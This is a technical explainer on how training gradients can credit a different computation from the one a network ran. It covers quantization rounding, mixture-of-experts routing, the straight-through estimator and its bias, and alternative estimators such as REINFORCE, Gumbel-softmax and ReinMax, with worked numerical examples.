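# When a neural network's gradients credit a different computation from the one it ran

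## The forward pass, the backward pass and what a gradient credits

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In each round of training, the network turns an input into an output (the forward pass), a loss function turns the output into a single number that grows as the output gets worse, and the backward pass uses that loss to compute an update signal for every parameter. In the textbook case, the update signal is the derivative of the computation that ran. Many current systems differ from the textbook case because they include steps such as rounding weights to a few allowed values, or choosing a few sub-networks out of many to process each token (the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit). Neither rounding nor choosing has a derivative that training can use, so engineers substitute something for the derivative, leave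 it out, or compute it on a different run. The parameters then receive credit for a different computation from the one that produced the output.

Backpropagation is the usual method for the backward pass. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented it in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts connection weights to shrink the gap between the actual and the desired output. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the derivative of a sequence of steps is the product of the steps' derivatives. Nerrise (2026) summarizes this as "upstream × local" in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a set of Stanford course slides. Each step multiplies the number it receives from the step after it by its own derivative and passes the result back.

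A network with one input x and two weights, w and v, is enough to see it. It computes h = w × x, then y = v × h, and the loss is L = (y − 1)², so the desired output is 1. With x = 2.5, w = 1.2 and v = 0.5, the forward pass gives h = 3, y = 1.5 and L = 0.25. The backward pass runs the other way:

- L changes with y at the rate 2(y − 1) = 1.
- y changes with v at the rate h = 3, so the derivative of L with respect to v is 1 × 3 = 3.
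- y changes with h at the rate v = 0.5, so the derivative of L with respect to h is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- h changes with w at the rate x = 2.5, so the derivative of L with respect to w is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25.

The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights, here 1.25 for w and 3 for v. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. With a multiple of 0.01, w falls to 1.1875 and v to 0.47, and the loss drops from 0.25 to about 0.156.

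The derivative of 1.25 predicts the effect of small changes in w. Raising w by 0.01 should raise the loss by 0.0125, and it actually raises it by 0.0127. For an increase of 1, the predicted rise is 1.25, but the actual rise is 2.81. A gradient "credits" a parameter only in the sense that it predicts the effect of a small change in it. People often expect the word to mean more. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, compares credit assignment to working out which moves won or lost a game of chess. A gradient does not show this. If y had been exactly 1, both derivatives would have been zero, even though setting either weight to zero would have ruined the output.

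### Where the derivative is zero and the output jumps

Suppose the network rounds w to the nearest whole number before using it. Now w = 1.2 acts as 1, so y = 1.25 and L = 0.0625. Moving w to 1.21 or 1.4 does not change the loss. At w = 1.5, the rounded weight becomes 2 and the loss jumps to 2.25. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is therefore zero except at isolated points, where it does not exist. Backpropagation multiplies by the zero derivative of the rounding step, so training never changes w.

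Thresholds behave the same way. A step function that outputs 0 below the origin and 1 above it is flat on both sides and has no derivative at the step. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists rounding, comparisons, indexing, sorting and top-k selection among the standard operations with zero gradients. JAX, a library that differentiates programs automatically, returns such zeros without a warning. In its documentation page *Higher-order derivatives*, the example code rounds 3.2 to 3.0 and prints a gradient of 0.0, which is correct but useless for training.

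Rounding enters real networks through quantization, which stores weights with few bits to save memory and computation. A uniform quantizer lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights. It divides each weight by the grid spacing, called the scale, adds an integer offset, called the zero-point, rounds, and clips the result to the available integers. The network computes with the value recovered by subtracting the zero-point and multiplying by the scale. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) gives the usual scale as the width of the weight range divided by the width of the integer range. For weights between −0.6 and 0.9 and the sixteen integers that four bits allow, the scale is 1.5/15 = 0.1 and the zero-point is 6. A weight of 0.234 becomes the integer 8 and is recovered as 0.2. With two bits, the scale grows to 0.5 and the same weight is recovered as 0.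 *OneComp* (2026) calls the difference between the original and recovered values the quantization error.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer holds many sub-networks, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) describes how this works. A small learned layer, the router, computes a raw score for every expert, and a softmax turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Top-k routing keeps the k highest, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the gate weights. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, weighted by the gate weights. Using only a few experts reduces the computation per token. The model in that paper has 20 billion parameters and 96 experts per layer, but a token uses half a billion parameters when one expert is active per layer.

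Many recent layers follow the design of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, and add a bias to each score before the selection to spread tokens evenly over the experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) explains that this bias affects which experts run but does not enter the gate weights, and that it receives no gradient. A separate rule adjusts it.

Top-k routing can make a layer's output jump when two experts' scores cross. Suppose k is 2 and three experts have scores 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 and would output 1, 2 and 10 for some token. The first two run, with gate weights of about 0.66 and 0.34, and the layer outputs 1.34. As the lower two scores both approach 0.25, the output approaches 1.33. Just past the tie, the third expert replaces the second and the output is 4. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes this discontinuity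 in general terms, noting that routers with almost identical parameters can activate different experts near ties.

Ordinary networks also contain choices. For example, the maximum of two numbers passes its gradient only to the larger one. When the two numbers are equal, switching between them doesn't change the output, so the function has a kink there rather than a jump. An MoE layer compares scores but outputs the experts' results, which can differ greatly even when the scores are equal, so its output can jump.

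### Stop-gradient and the one-line substitute

Engineers control the backward pass with an operation called stop-gradient. In the forward pass it returns its input unchanged. In differentiation, as JAX defines it, the value counts as a constant, so no update signal flows through it. One line of code then suffices to combine a hard forward value with a soft derivative:

```
y = soft + stop_gradient(hard - soft)
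```

In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel and y equals the hard value. In the backward pass, the bracket is a constant, so y has the derivative of the soft value. With soft = 3.2 and hard = 3, y is 3.0 and the derivative is 1, and JAX's example prints the same values for its version of the trick. This method is the straight-through estimator (STE), and the derivative it supplies is a surrogate gradient. Paulus and colleagues trace the idea to Rosenblatt's single-layer perceptrons of 1957, which used the derivative of the identity in place of the derivative of a binary output.

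This device is also used outside neural networks. In *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, Vilar and Saiz (2026) simulate chemical systems in which reactions fire at random, one at a time. Their forward pass fires exactly one reaction, as chemistry requires, while the backward pass differentiates a smoothed choice among all the reactions. They accept a biased gradient because, they argue, optimization needs a useful direction of descent, not an exact one. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of how networks compute and learn, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) also class surrogate gradients as approximate, unlike the exact gradients of backpropagation.

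In the small network with the rounded weight, the STE computes the derivative at the rounded value, 0.5 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 0.625, and uses it as the gradient for w. This is the rate at which the loss would change if the rounded weight could move off its grid. It is wrong for w itself, since raising w from 1.2 to 1.21 doesn't change the loss.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The rounded weight is an example of the simplest mismatch, in which training **replaces a derivative**. In quantization-aware training (QAT), the forward pass uses the rounded weights, also called the deployed weights, while the updates go to a full-precision copy called the shadow weights. *WinQ* (2026) describes the usual step, in which the training algorithm uses the gradient of the deployed weights as the gradient of the shadow weights. PyTorch's documentation, *Quantization-Aware Training (QAT)* (2026), calls the forward half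 "fake quantization" because the numbers take only grid values but stay in an ordinary high-precision format.

MoE training, by contrast, normally leaves a term out of the derivative. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative of the layer's output into two terms, one for the gate weights of the experts that ran and one for the selection itself. The selection stays constant over whole regions of router scores and changes abruptly at their borders. Conventional training keeps the first term and drops the second. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), which trains small bilingual language models, states that gradients in its MoE layers flow through the selected weights and the expert computations, but not through the selection indices.

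Leaving a term out differs from replacing a derivative because it puts no false number into the calculation. Away from ties the dropped term is zero, so what remains is the exact derivative for small changes. In the three-expert example, the gradient predicts that raising the second expert's raw score by 0.01 will raise the output by 0.00225, and it does. But the gradient contains no information about jumps. If the same raw score is lowered by 0.09, the gradient predicts that the output will fall by 0.02, but the third expert replaces the second and the output rises from 1.34 to 3.92.

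The omission matters more when the selection is random, because the average loss then varies smoothly with the probability of each choice and the missing part of the gradient is no longer zero. Gong, Sun and Li (2026), in *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients*, identify this part as a policy gradient, a term from reinforcement learning that makes a choice more likely when its loss was lower than a baseline. It indicates which experts to select, whereas the usual gradient indicates only how to weight those already selected. They say most earlier methods omit or approximate it because it is so noisy.

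A layer's forward pass doesn't show which of the two mismatches it has, because that depends on the training code. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes both cases for the same top-k layer. The conventional method restricts the router's gradient to the selected experts. A straight-through version treats top-k as the identity in the backward pass, so gradients reach the routing weights of all experts.

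Sometimes training computes every derivative correctly, but for a different run from the one that generated the answer. This happens in reinforcement learning for language models, where one program often generates the answers and another computes the updates. When experts' scores are close, the two programs may rank them differently and run different experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradients for a fixed set of experts and shows that they depend on the set chosen; an expert outside the set receives no gradient from that token. In the three-expert example, the output falls at a rate of 0.23 as the first expert's raw score rises if experts one and two run, but at a rate of 1.97 if experts one and three run, so the rate that is exact for one run is badly wrong for the other.

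Finally, designers may **mask credit on purpose**. The JAX documentation gives the example of temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate of how good a situation is by comparing it with a target, the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation. The target depends on the same parameters as the estimate, but the method ignores this dependence by using a stop-gradient on the target. In the worked example, the update for the first parameter is 1.2 with the stop-gradient and −1.2 without it. The documentation notes that the update with the stop-gradient "is not the gradient of any loss function". *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) uses separate stop-gradients to control which parts of the loss train the experts and which train the routers. One version of its loss includes a term that always equals zero and is there only to train the routers.

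### Updating a model and explaining it

The gradients described so far are used to change a model, but researchers also use gradients to explain a model without changing it. They differentiate an output with respect to the input or an internal component, and read the result as an attribution, a score for how much that part contributed to the output. The calculus is the same, but the quantity being differentiated is different, and the operations along the path may be too.

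Take a network trained with rounded weights and straight-through updates. Once training ends, the deployed weights are constants. The derivative of the output with respect to the input passes through no weight rounding and can be exact, even though every update that shaped those weights used a surrogate. (If the network also rounds its intermediate values, the problem returns.)

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 game console as a differentiable program so that researchers could test explanation methods on a machine whose workings they know completely. The program involves no training, and its forward pass exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator on all 64 supported games. Reading a byte of memory has an exact derivative with respect to the byte's content, so researchers can trace a given pixel to the byte of the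 game cartridge that accounts for it. For a conditional branch, however, the program uses the derivative of a smooth gate whose steepness the engineers choose. At the operating point plotted in the paper, steepness settings of 2, 6 and 20 give slopes of about 0.47, 0.89 and 0.13. The game plays identically under all three, so part of any attribution that passes through such a branch reflects the steepness setting rather than the machine.

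In an MoE model, the same omission can affect both uses. With the selected experts held fixed, the derivative with respect to an input word is exact for small changes but leaves out the word's effect on which experts ran. Methods that add up gradients over a series of inputs, such as Integrated Gradients, may cross several jumps where the selection changes.

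## The straight-through estimator

Geoffrey Hinton described the straight-through estimator in an online lecture course in 2012, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville named it in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013). They wanted networks in which small gating units switch other units on or off for each input, an early relative of today's mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers. A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 has no useful derivative, so they compared several ways of training such gates on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset. Their network had 2,000 hidden units, and the gates kept about a tenth of them active.

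The straight-through gates reached a test error of 1.39%. Gates trained with an unbiased estimator, one whose average over random draws equals the true gradient, reached 1.89%. They also needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network's. Noise-free rectifier gates reached 1.60%. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so the gap between 1.39% and 1.60% is 21 images. These results show that a biased gradient can train gates, but a gap this small is weak evidence that it trains them better.

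### Thresholds and categories

A stochastic binary unit receives a number a, draws random noise z, and outputs 1 if z is below a and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability F(a), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. For logistic noise, F is the sigmoid function. In the backward pass, the unit receives the derivative of the loss with respect to its output and must pass back a derivative with respect to a.

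Hinton's version multiplies the incoming signal by F′(a), the rate at which the probability of a 1 grows with a. The formula that Bengio and colleagues printed multiplies it by 1, as if the threshold were the identity. Their 2013 paper credits this second version to Hinton, but Shekhovtsov and Yanush (2020), in *Reintroducing Straight-Through Estimators as Principled Methods for Stochastic Binary Networks*, point out that it is not his. At a = 2 with logistic noise, F′ is about 0.105, so the identity version sends back a signal about 9.5 times as large. Bengio and colleagues got better results with the identity version, but Shekhovtsov and Yanush found it less accurate for hidden units, both in theory and in experiments.

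Most binary networks use a fixed threshold without noise and a hand-picked derivative. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that several popular choices of derivative are the densities of particular noise distributions. The clipped identity, which passes the gradient when a lies between −1 and 1 and blocks it otherwise, corresponds to uniform noise, and the derivative of tanh corresponds to logistic noise. The scale of the derivative also matters. One published variant left out a factor of 2 that units with outputs −1 and 1 require, and it trained substantially worse at all three learning rates they tried.

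When a network chooses among several categories, a softmax turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities π. The forward pass draws one category and represents it as a one-hot vector D, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 elsewhere. The backward pass differentiates the softmax as if D had been π. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) describes a general version in which any differentiable function of the logits can replace the softmax. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) treats a combinatorial solver as the identity function in the backward pass.

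With the softmax, the update signal for logit i is πᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to entry i of D and ḡ is the average of these derivatives weighted by π. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the network draws the first category, and the derivatives are 1, 0 and −2. Then ḡ is 0.1 and the signals are 0.45, −0.03 and −0.42. Gradient descent will make the third category more likely, even though the network did not draw it and its derivative of −2 is extrapolated from a run that used the first category.

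In a decision tree, one leaf produces the output, but the STE updates the tests at all internal nodes using the values of all the leaves. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) accepts using the values of leaves one decision away from the leaf that produced the output, but calls using the rest inappropriate. The same question arises when engineers apply the STE to the routers of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, where they must decide whether experts that did not run should affect the router's update.

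The straight-through estimator (STE) can also fail when applied in the wrong place. If a program multiplies two hard functions, f and g, Paulus and colleagues warn against applying the STE to each one separately. By the product rule, the derivative of f × g is f′g + fg′, so if both hard values are 0, the gradient is 0 whatever surrogates replace f′ and g′. Applying the STE once, to the product, avoids this problem.

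### A slope in place of a jump

If D is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average loss is p × L(1) + (1 − p) × L(0). Its derivative with respect to p is L(1) − L(0), the jump in the loss when D switches from 0 to 1. Computing this jump takes two evaluations of the network for each binary unit, and a network may have thousands of units. The STE instead uses the slope L′(D) at the sampled value of D. Because 0 and 1 are a distance of 1 apart, this slope is a first-order approximation of the jump, and it is exact when L is a straight line between 0 and 1.

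The argument for categories has the same shape. Write Iᵢ for the one-hot vector of category i and f for the loss. The true gradient is the sum over i of f(Iᵢ) × dπᵢ/dθ, where θ stands for the logits. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and subtracting the average loss from every f(Iᵢ) changes nothing. This gives

```
true gradient = Σi Σj πj · [ f(Ii) − f(Ij) ] · dπi/dθ
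```

Suppose the bracket is replaced with f′(Iⱼ) · (Iᵢ − Iⱼ), a straight-line extrapolation from the drawn category j to another category i. The −Iⱼ term drops out because the derivatives sum to 0. This leaves the average of f′(D) · dπ/dθ over draws of D, which is the average straight-through update. *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* (2023) established this connection, and *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) gives the derivation in this form. Shekhovtsov and Yanush show that with many independent binary units, the STE is exact on average if the loss is linear in each unit while the others stay fixed. If the loss is linear in all of them together, every draw gives the exact gradient.

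Suppose instead that the loss is (D − 0.45)². It is 0.3025 when D = 1 and 0.2025 when D = 0, so its average is 0.2025 + 0.1p. The true gradient with respect to p is 0.1 everywhere, so gradient descent should push p down to 0.

The slope of the loss is 2(D − 0.45), which is 1.1 at D = 1 and −0.9 at D = 0. The STE's gradient estimate therefore averages 1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45). This is negative whenever p is below 0.45, so training raises p when it should lower it. Above 0.45, the estimate has the right sign but usually the wrong size. Training settles at p = 0.45, where the average loss is 0.2475, higher than the 0.2025 at p = 0.

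*Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) uses this form of the estimator, with p itself as the parameter, and acknowledges that it is biased. Bengio and colleagues had written that the estimator "has the right sign" for a single layer of neurons, with no guarantee for deeper networks. But the example has only one unit, and the estimator's average has the wrong sign over almost half the range of p. Shekhovtsov and Yanush give another example, in which x is −1 or 1 and the loss is x². The loss is always 1, so the true gradient is 0, but the STE has a nonzero average for almost every setting of the unit.

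The update 2(p − 0.45) is the exact derivative of (p − 0.45)², the loss the network would have if it could output the average value of D instead of D itself. In this case the STE optimizes a real objective, but not the intended one.

The bias also depends on how the loss is written. Since D is 0 or 1, D² equals D, and (D − 0.45)² equals 0.2025 + 0.1D for both values. In the second form the slope is 0.1 at every draw, and the STE is exact. Any loss on binary variables can be rewritten this way, as Shekhovtsov and Yanush note, although finding the right form for a deep network is impractical. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the true gradient depends only on the loss at the discrete values, while these estimators differentiate one particular continuous extension of it. Two networks that agree on every input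 they can receive may therefore train differently under these estimators.

### An update that matches no extension of the objective

The STE follows the gradient of a neighboring objective in the example above, but *AAC* (Le and Ngo, 2026) proves that this is not always the case. In the paper's route-planning problem, a search program estimates the distance between two places from stored distances to a few landmarks. Higher estimates are better because none can exceed the true distance. Training selects which landmarks to store.

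The counterexample in the appendix has two landmarks, with signed values 2 and −1 for the route in question. The estimate is the absolute value, so the landmarks give 2 and 1. During training, a soft selection puts weight p on the first and 1 − p on the second, so the soft objective is |2p − (1 − p)| = |3p − 1|. At p = 0.4, its derivative is +3. Training maximizes this objective, so p should rise toward the first landmark, which gives the larger estimate.

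The straight-through version selects whichever landmark has more weight. At p = 0.4 that is the second, so the forward pass computes |−1|. The slope of the absolute value at −1 is −1, the slope of 3p − 1 is 3, and their product is −3. The update has the right size and the opposite sign, and it drives p toward the worse landmark. (The soft objective is no perfect guide either. Below p = 1/3 its own derivative is −3.)

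The update is −3 for every p below 1/2 and +3 for every p above it. A continuous function of p with this derivative would fall by 1.5 and then rise by 1.5 between p = 0 and p = 1, ending where it began. But the real objective is 1 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1, so no continuous extension of it has this update as its derivative. The proof uses a selection without random noise, in which the forward value depends only on which side of 1/2 the weight lies.

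In a larger experiment on directed graphs, the landmarks that Le and Ngo selected with straight-through training scored lower on average than landmarks spread out by a simple rule that ignores the queries. They had also proved that the best soft selection is no better than the best hard one, so softening the selection does not change the best achievable score. The training method failed to find the best selection, but the experiment does not show whether the sign error was the reason.

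### Whether there is a gradient to approximate

An estimator can be biased only relative to a true gradient. Random units have such a gradient because the average loss varies smoothly with their probabilities. For a fixed threshold, whether one exists depends on what the threshold acts on.

Suppose a filter passes an input x if x exceeds a threshold t and blocks it otherwise. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is 0.2 for passing an input and x for blocking it. A small change in t almost never alters the decision for a given input, so the derivative of each input's loss is 0, and backpropagation averages these zeros to get 0. But the average loss is t²/2 + 0.2(1 − t), and its derivative is t − 0.2. At t = 0.5 the true gradient is 0.3, so lowering the threshold would reduce the average loss.

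The missing quantity is a boundary term. Raising t slightly changes the decision for inputs right at the threshold. The number of these inputs is proportional to their density there, which is 1, and the loss on each changes by the jump between blocking and passing, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The gradient is the density times the jump, or 0.3. The derivative of the average loss differs from the average of the derivatives because each individual loss is discontinuous. Gourevitch and colleagues make the same point about random sampling, where differentiating through the draw gives 0 although the true gradient is nonzero. With a finite training set, the average loss is a staircase rather than a smooth curve, but with millions of examples the steps are tiny.

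In Shekhovtsov and Yanush's formula for noisy units, the true gradient with respect to a is the product of the same two factors, the noise density F′(a) and the jump in the loss when the unit flips. Hinton's version of the STE uses the exact density and approximates only the jump. The identity version also replaces the density with 1. With a fixed threshold, the density is that of the data, and the hand-picked derivative is in effect a guess about how many inputs lie close to the threshold. Researchers who train JumpReLU thresholds in interpretability tools estimate this density from inputs in a narrow window around the threshold.

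Averaging over data does not smooth out the effect of rounding a weight. The network uses the same rounded weight for every example, so each example's loss jumps at the same values of the unrounded weight. The average loss is still flat between those jumps, so its gradient there is zero, and the STE has no other gradient to approximate.

Rounding at random would give the average loss a nonzero slope in w. Suppose the earlier two-weight network has w = 1.2 and rounds it up to 2 with probability 0.2 and down to 1 with probability 0.8. The loss is 2.25 at 2 and 0.0625 at 1, so the average loss rises with w at a rate of 2.25 − 0.0625, or about 2.19. The straight-through derivative is 3.75 at 2 and 0.625 at 1, so it averages 0.2 × 3.75 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.25, which is the derivative for the same network without rounding. For binary weights, Shekhovtsov and Yanush use randomness in this way, so that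 each shadow weight sets the probability that the deployed weight is 1 rather than −1.

Most quantization-aware training rounds deterministically, and there the STE is better understood as a search rule than as an estimate, and it can search in the wrong direction. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) gives an example in which training rounds a parameter θ to a whole number ψ and minimizes ψ³ − ψ/4. This loss is −0.75, 0 and 0.75 at ψ = −1, 0 and 1, so lowering θ never increases it. But when θ rounds to 0, the slope is −0.25, so training raises θ. Once θ passes 0.5, it rounds to 1, the slope becomes 2.75 and training lowers θ again, which traps it near 0.5. The paper calls this an edge case and notes that momentum, which keeps a parameter moving in the direction of its recent updates, can free it.

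### Why training works anyway

A small enough step lowers the loss as long as the update makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the true gradient. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) proved that some surrogates meet this condition in a simple model. The network has two linear layers with a hard 0/1 threshold between them. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a second network of the same form with fixed weights. Averaging over these inputs makes the loss smooth, so a true gradient exists, and it consists of boundary terms.

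"Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets" (Yin et al., 2019) compares three surrogates for the derivative of the threshold. With the derivative of a rectifier, or of a rectifier clipped at 1, the average update correlates positively with the true gradient and training converges to a critical point of the average loss. With the identity, training can become unstable near certain local minima, because the update does not vanish there. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a poorly chosen surrogate caused similar instability. The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, a single layer of thresholds and labels that the network can reproduce exactly, none of which holds for a language model.

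Shekhovtsov and Yanush give a condition that does not depend on the data distribution. For a single layer of noisy binary units, the average straight-through update is guaranteed to point the right way if, for every unit, the average slope of the loss is larger than a bound on how fast the slope can change. In the (D − 0.45)² example, rewritten for values −1 and 1, the average slope is p − 0.45 and the bound is 0.5, so the guarantee holds only when p is above 0.95. The sign is correct whenever p is above 0.45. The condition is stricter than this example requires because it covers every loss with the same bound.

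They also found that width reduces the bias, at least at the start of training, which is more useful in practice. When a layer has many binary units, flipping one of them changes the next layer's input only slightly, and most losses are nearly linear over such a short distance. In the squared-loss example, the bias looked fatal with one unit, but it is almost harmless when the average of 100 independent units replaces D. If each unit equals 1 with probability 0.3, the true gradient for one unit's probability is −0.00296 and the straight-through average is −0.00300, an error of about 1%. If all the units share one probability, the best value is 0.4495 and the STE stops at 0.45.

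The exact shape of the surrogate also seems to matter less than one might think. In *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024) prove that a large class of smooth replacements for the rounding derivative trains a network with quantized weights almost the same way as the plain STE, once the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted to match. A better approximation of the derivative therefore cannot explain the results of many of the more elaborate surrogates.

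Work on spiking neural networks supports the same conclusion. The units in these networks emit a brief pulse when an internal voltage crosses a threshold, and researchers train them by replacing the derivative of the pulse with a smooth bump around the threshold. In *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function in Spiking Neural Networks*, Zenke and Vogels (2021) found that training worked with many bump shapes but was sensitive to the bump's scale.

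Another reason is that the rest of the network can adapt to a wrong backward pass. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap et al., 2016) showed this with a method called feedback alignment. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that the forward pass used, but feedback alignment uses fixed random weights for this step. The networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually changed until the random backward weights delivered a useful signal.

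A simple example is a network with one input, x = 1, and two weights, w and v. It computes h = w × x and y = v × h. The desired output is 1, so the error is e = y − 1. Leaving out constant factors, the exact updates are −e × w for v and −e × v for w. Feedback alignment replaces v in the update for w with a fixed number b. For small steps, the change in v is then w/b times the change in w, so v − w²/(2b) stays constant throughout training. A large enough change in w therefore gives v the same sign as b, whatever v was at the start.

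With the backward weight b fixed at 1, the forward weight v starting at −0.5 and w starting at 0, the first update to w goes in the wrong direction because v and b have opposite signs. The squared error rises from 1 to about 1.42. But v increases with w² and becomes positive, like b, once w passes 1. The updates to w then have the correct sign, and training ends at w ≈ 1.52 and v ≈ 0.66, where the output is exactly 1.

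Feedback alignment is only an analogy for the STE, since it replaces a weight and not the derivative of a hard step. But it does show that one cannot judge a surrogate only by its accuracy at the start of training. It also makes such updates harder to read as credit, because for part of the run the weight w moved in a direction that made the output worse, and that movement was necessary for what came later.

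### Bias against variance

Reducing the bias of the STE usually increases its variance, the scatter of the estimate from one random draw to the next. REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator, is the unbiased extreme of this tradeoff. It multiplies the loss of each draw by the derivative of that draw's log-probability, and never uses the slope of the loss. In the (D − 0.45)² example at p = 0.5, it returns 0.605 when D = 1 and −0.405 when D = 0, which averages to the correct 0.1.

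Adding 10 to the loss leaves the true gradient unchanged, but the two values become 20.6 and −20.4. Their average is still 0.1, but detecting it would now take tens of thousands of draws. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average loss, removes this problem, and Bengio and colleagues derived the baseline with the least variance. In a large network, the other random units also make the loss fluctuate, and a simple baseline does not remove that variation. *MuProp* (2015) combined an unbiased estimator with a backpropagated correction to reduce the variance, and it significantly outperformed the STE on some tasks.

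**Gumbel-softmax** still backpropagates through a soft approximation of the sample, but uses a different approximation. It adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logits. Picking the largest noisy logit draws a category with exactly the right probabilities, and dividing the noisy logits by a temperature and taking their softmax gives a smooth approximation of that pick. The straight-through version uses the hard pick in the forward pass and the softmax in the backward pass. A low temperature brings the softmax closer to the hard pick and reduces the bias, but makes the gradient close to 0 for most draws and very large for a few. Gumbel-Rao, a refinement, draws the category first and averages the gradient over several noise values that would have produced it. This lowers the variance but takes roughly three times as long to run.

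*Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation* introduced **ReinMax**, which approximates the jump better than the STE does. The STE extrapolates from the slope at one end, while ReinMax averages the slopes at both ends, as in the trapezoidal rule. In the running example, the slopes are −0.9 and 1.1, their average is 0.1, and the estimate is exact in expectation. This holds for every quadratic loss. For a loss of D³, the slopes are 0 and 3, so ReinMax gives 1.5, but the true jump is 1.

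ReinMax needs only one run of the network per update because it reweights the draws so that each end contributes half of the average, however rarely the network draws it. If p is 0.05, a draw of D = 1 is weighted by 10. In the example, a single ReinMax estimate is then either 11 or about −0.47, while the STE gives 1.1 or −0.9.

Wang and Bui measured how much the gradient varies in a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few discrete choices and reconstructs it. With the input images fixed, the standard deviation of the gradient was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the STE. They then built two ReinMax variants that use ideas from Gumbel-softmax to reduce this variation. ReinMax-Rao adds some bias, and ReinMax-CV is meant to correct for it. The table below gives training losses on MNIST, where lower is better. The column headings give the number of categories and the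 number of discrete variables.

| Estimator | 8 × 4 | 64 × 8 | 10 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 136.40 | 113.97 | 136.73 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 127.59 | 103.87 | 99.80 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 125.65 | 112.48 | 102.28 |
| ReinMax | 125.08 | 101.09 | 98.50 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.31 | 100.24 | 98.61 |
| ReinMax-CV | 124.94 | 100.66 | 98.07 |

The plain STE is worst in every column, by a wide margin in the last. The ReinMax variants differ little, and the one with the lowest variance does best with 64 categories. Wang and Bui also looked for a more accurate rule than the trapezoid and concluded that the obvious candidates are impractical. Simpson's rule needs the slope at a point halfway between two categories, where the network should never have to operate, and another rule needs second derivatives.

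Hooper and Shekhovtsov (2026), in *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators*, asked which estimators of this kind are possible. They define the class as estimators that are linear in the loss, so that the estimate for a sum of two losses is the sum of the two estimates, and unbiased whenever the loss is linear. The STE and ReinMax both belong to the class. They also proved that ReinMax is identical to ZGR, an earlier estimator derived differently, as the zero-temperature limit of Gumbel-Rao.

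Within this class, Hooper and Shekhovtsov derived the estimators with the least variance for a given limit on bias. The one with the strictest limit, like ReinMax, has no bias for quadratic losses. They report that their estimators are competitive with or better than every existing one. But *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) says that Hooper and Shekhovtsov's estimator does not consistently outperform ReinMax in practice, despite its lower variance in theory.

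He and Wu's method, Fini, extends the idea to counts and other discrete quantities. Its gradient estimate is exact on average for all polynomial losses up to a chosen degree. Among the formulas that meet this requirement, Fini uses the one with the smallest weights. They tested it on autoencoders whose hidden variables are Poisson counts, such as the number of times a neuron fires. On MNIST with black-and-white pixels, the version exact up to degree 3 scored −118.6, compared with −125.9 for ReinMax (higher is better). ReinMax had to treat each possible count as a separate category, which adds variance. On simulated neural recordings, REINFORCE scored −333.2, Gumbel-softmax −331.9 and the degree-2 version of Fini −330.6.

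Raising the degree did not always help, and He and Wu prove that no degree would be enough. A loss can be 1 at one particular count, 0 at all the others, and flat at every whole number, with smooth bumps in between. Its slope is then 0 at every count the network can sample, so any estimator built from those slopes returns 0. But the average loss equals the probability of that one count, and its gradient is not 0. An estimator that uses only slopes at the sampled values must therefore be wrong for some losses. Avoiding this error requires using the values of the loss itself, as REINFORCE does.

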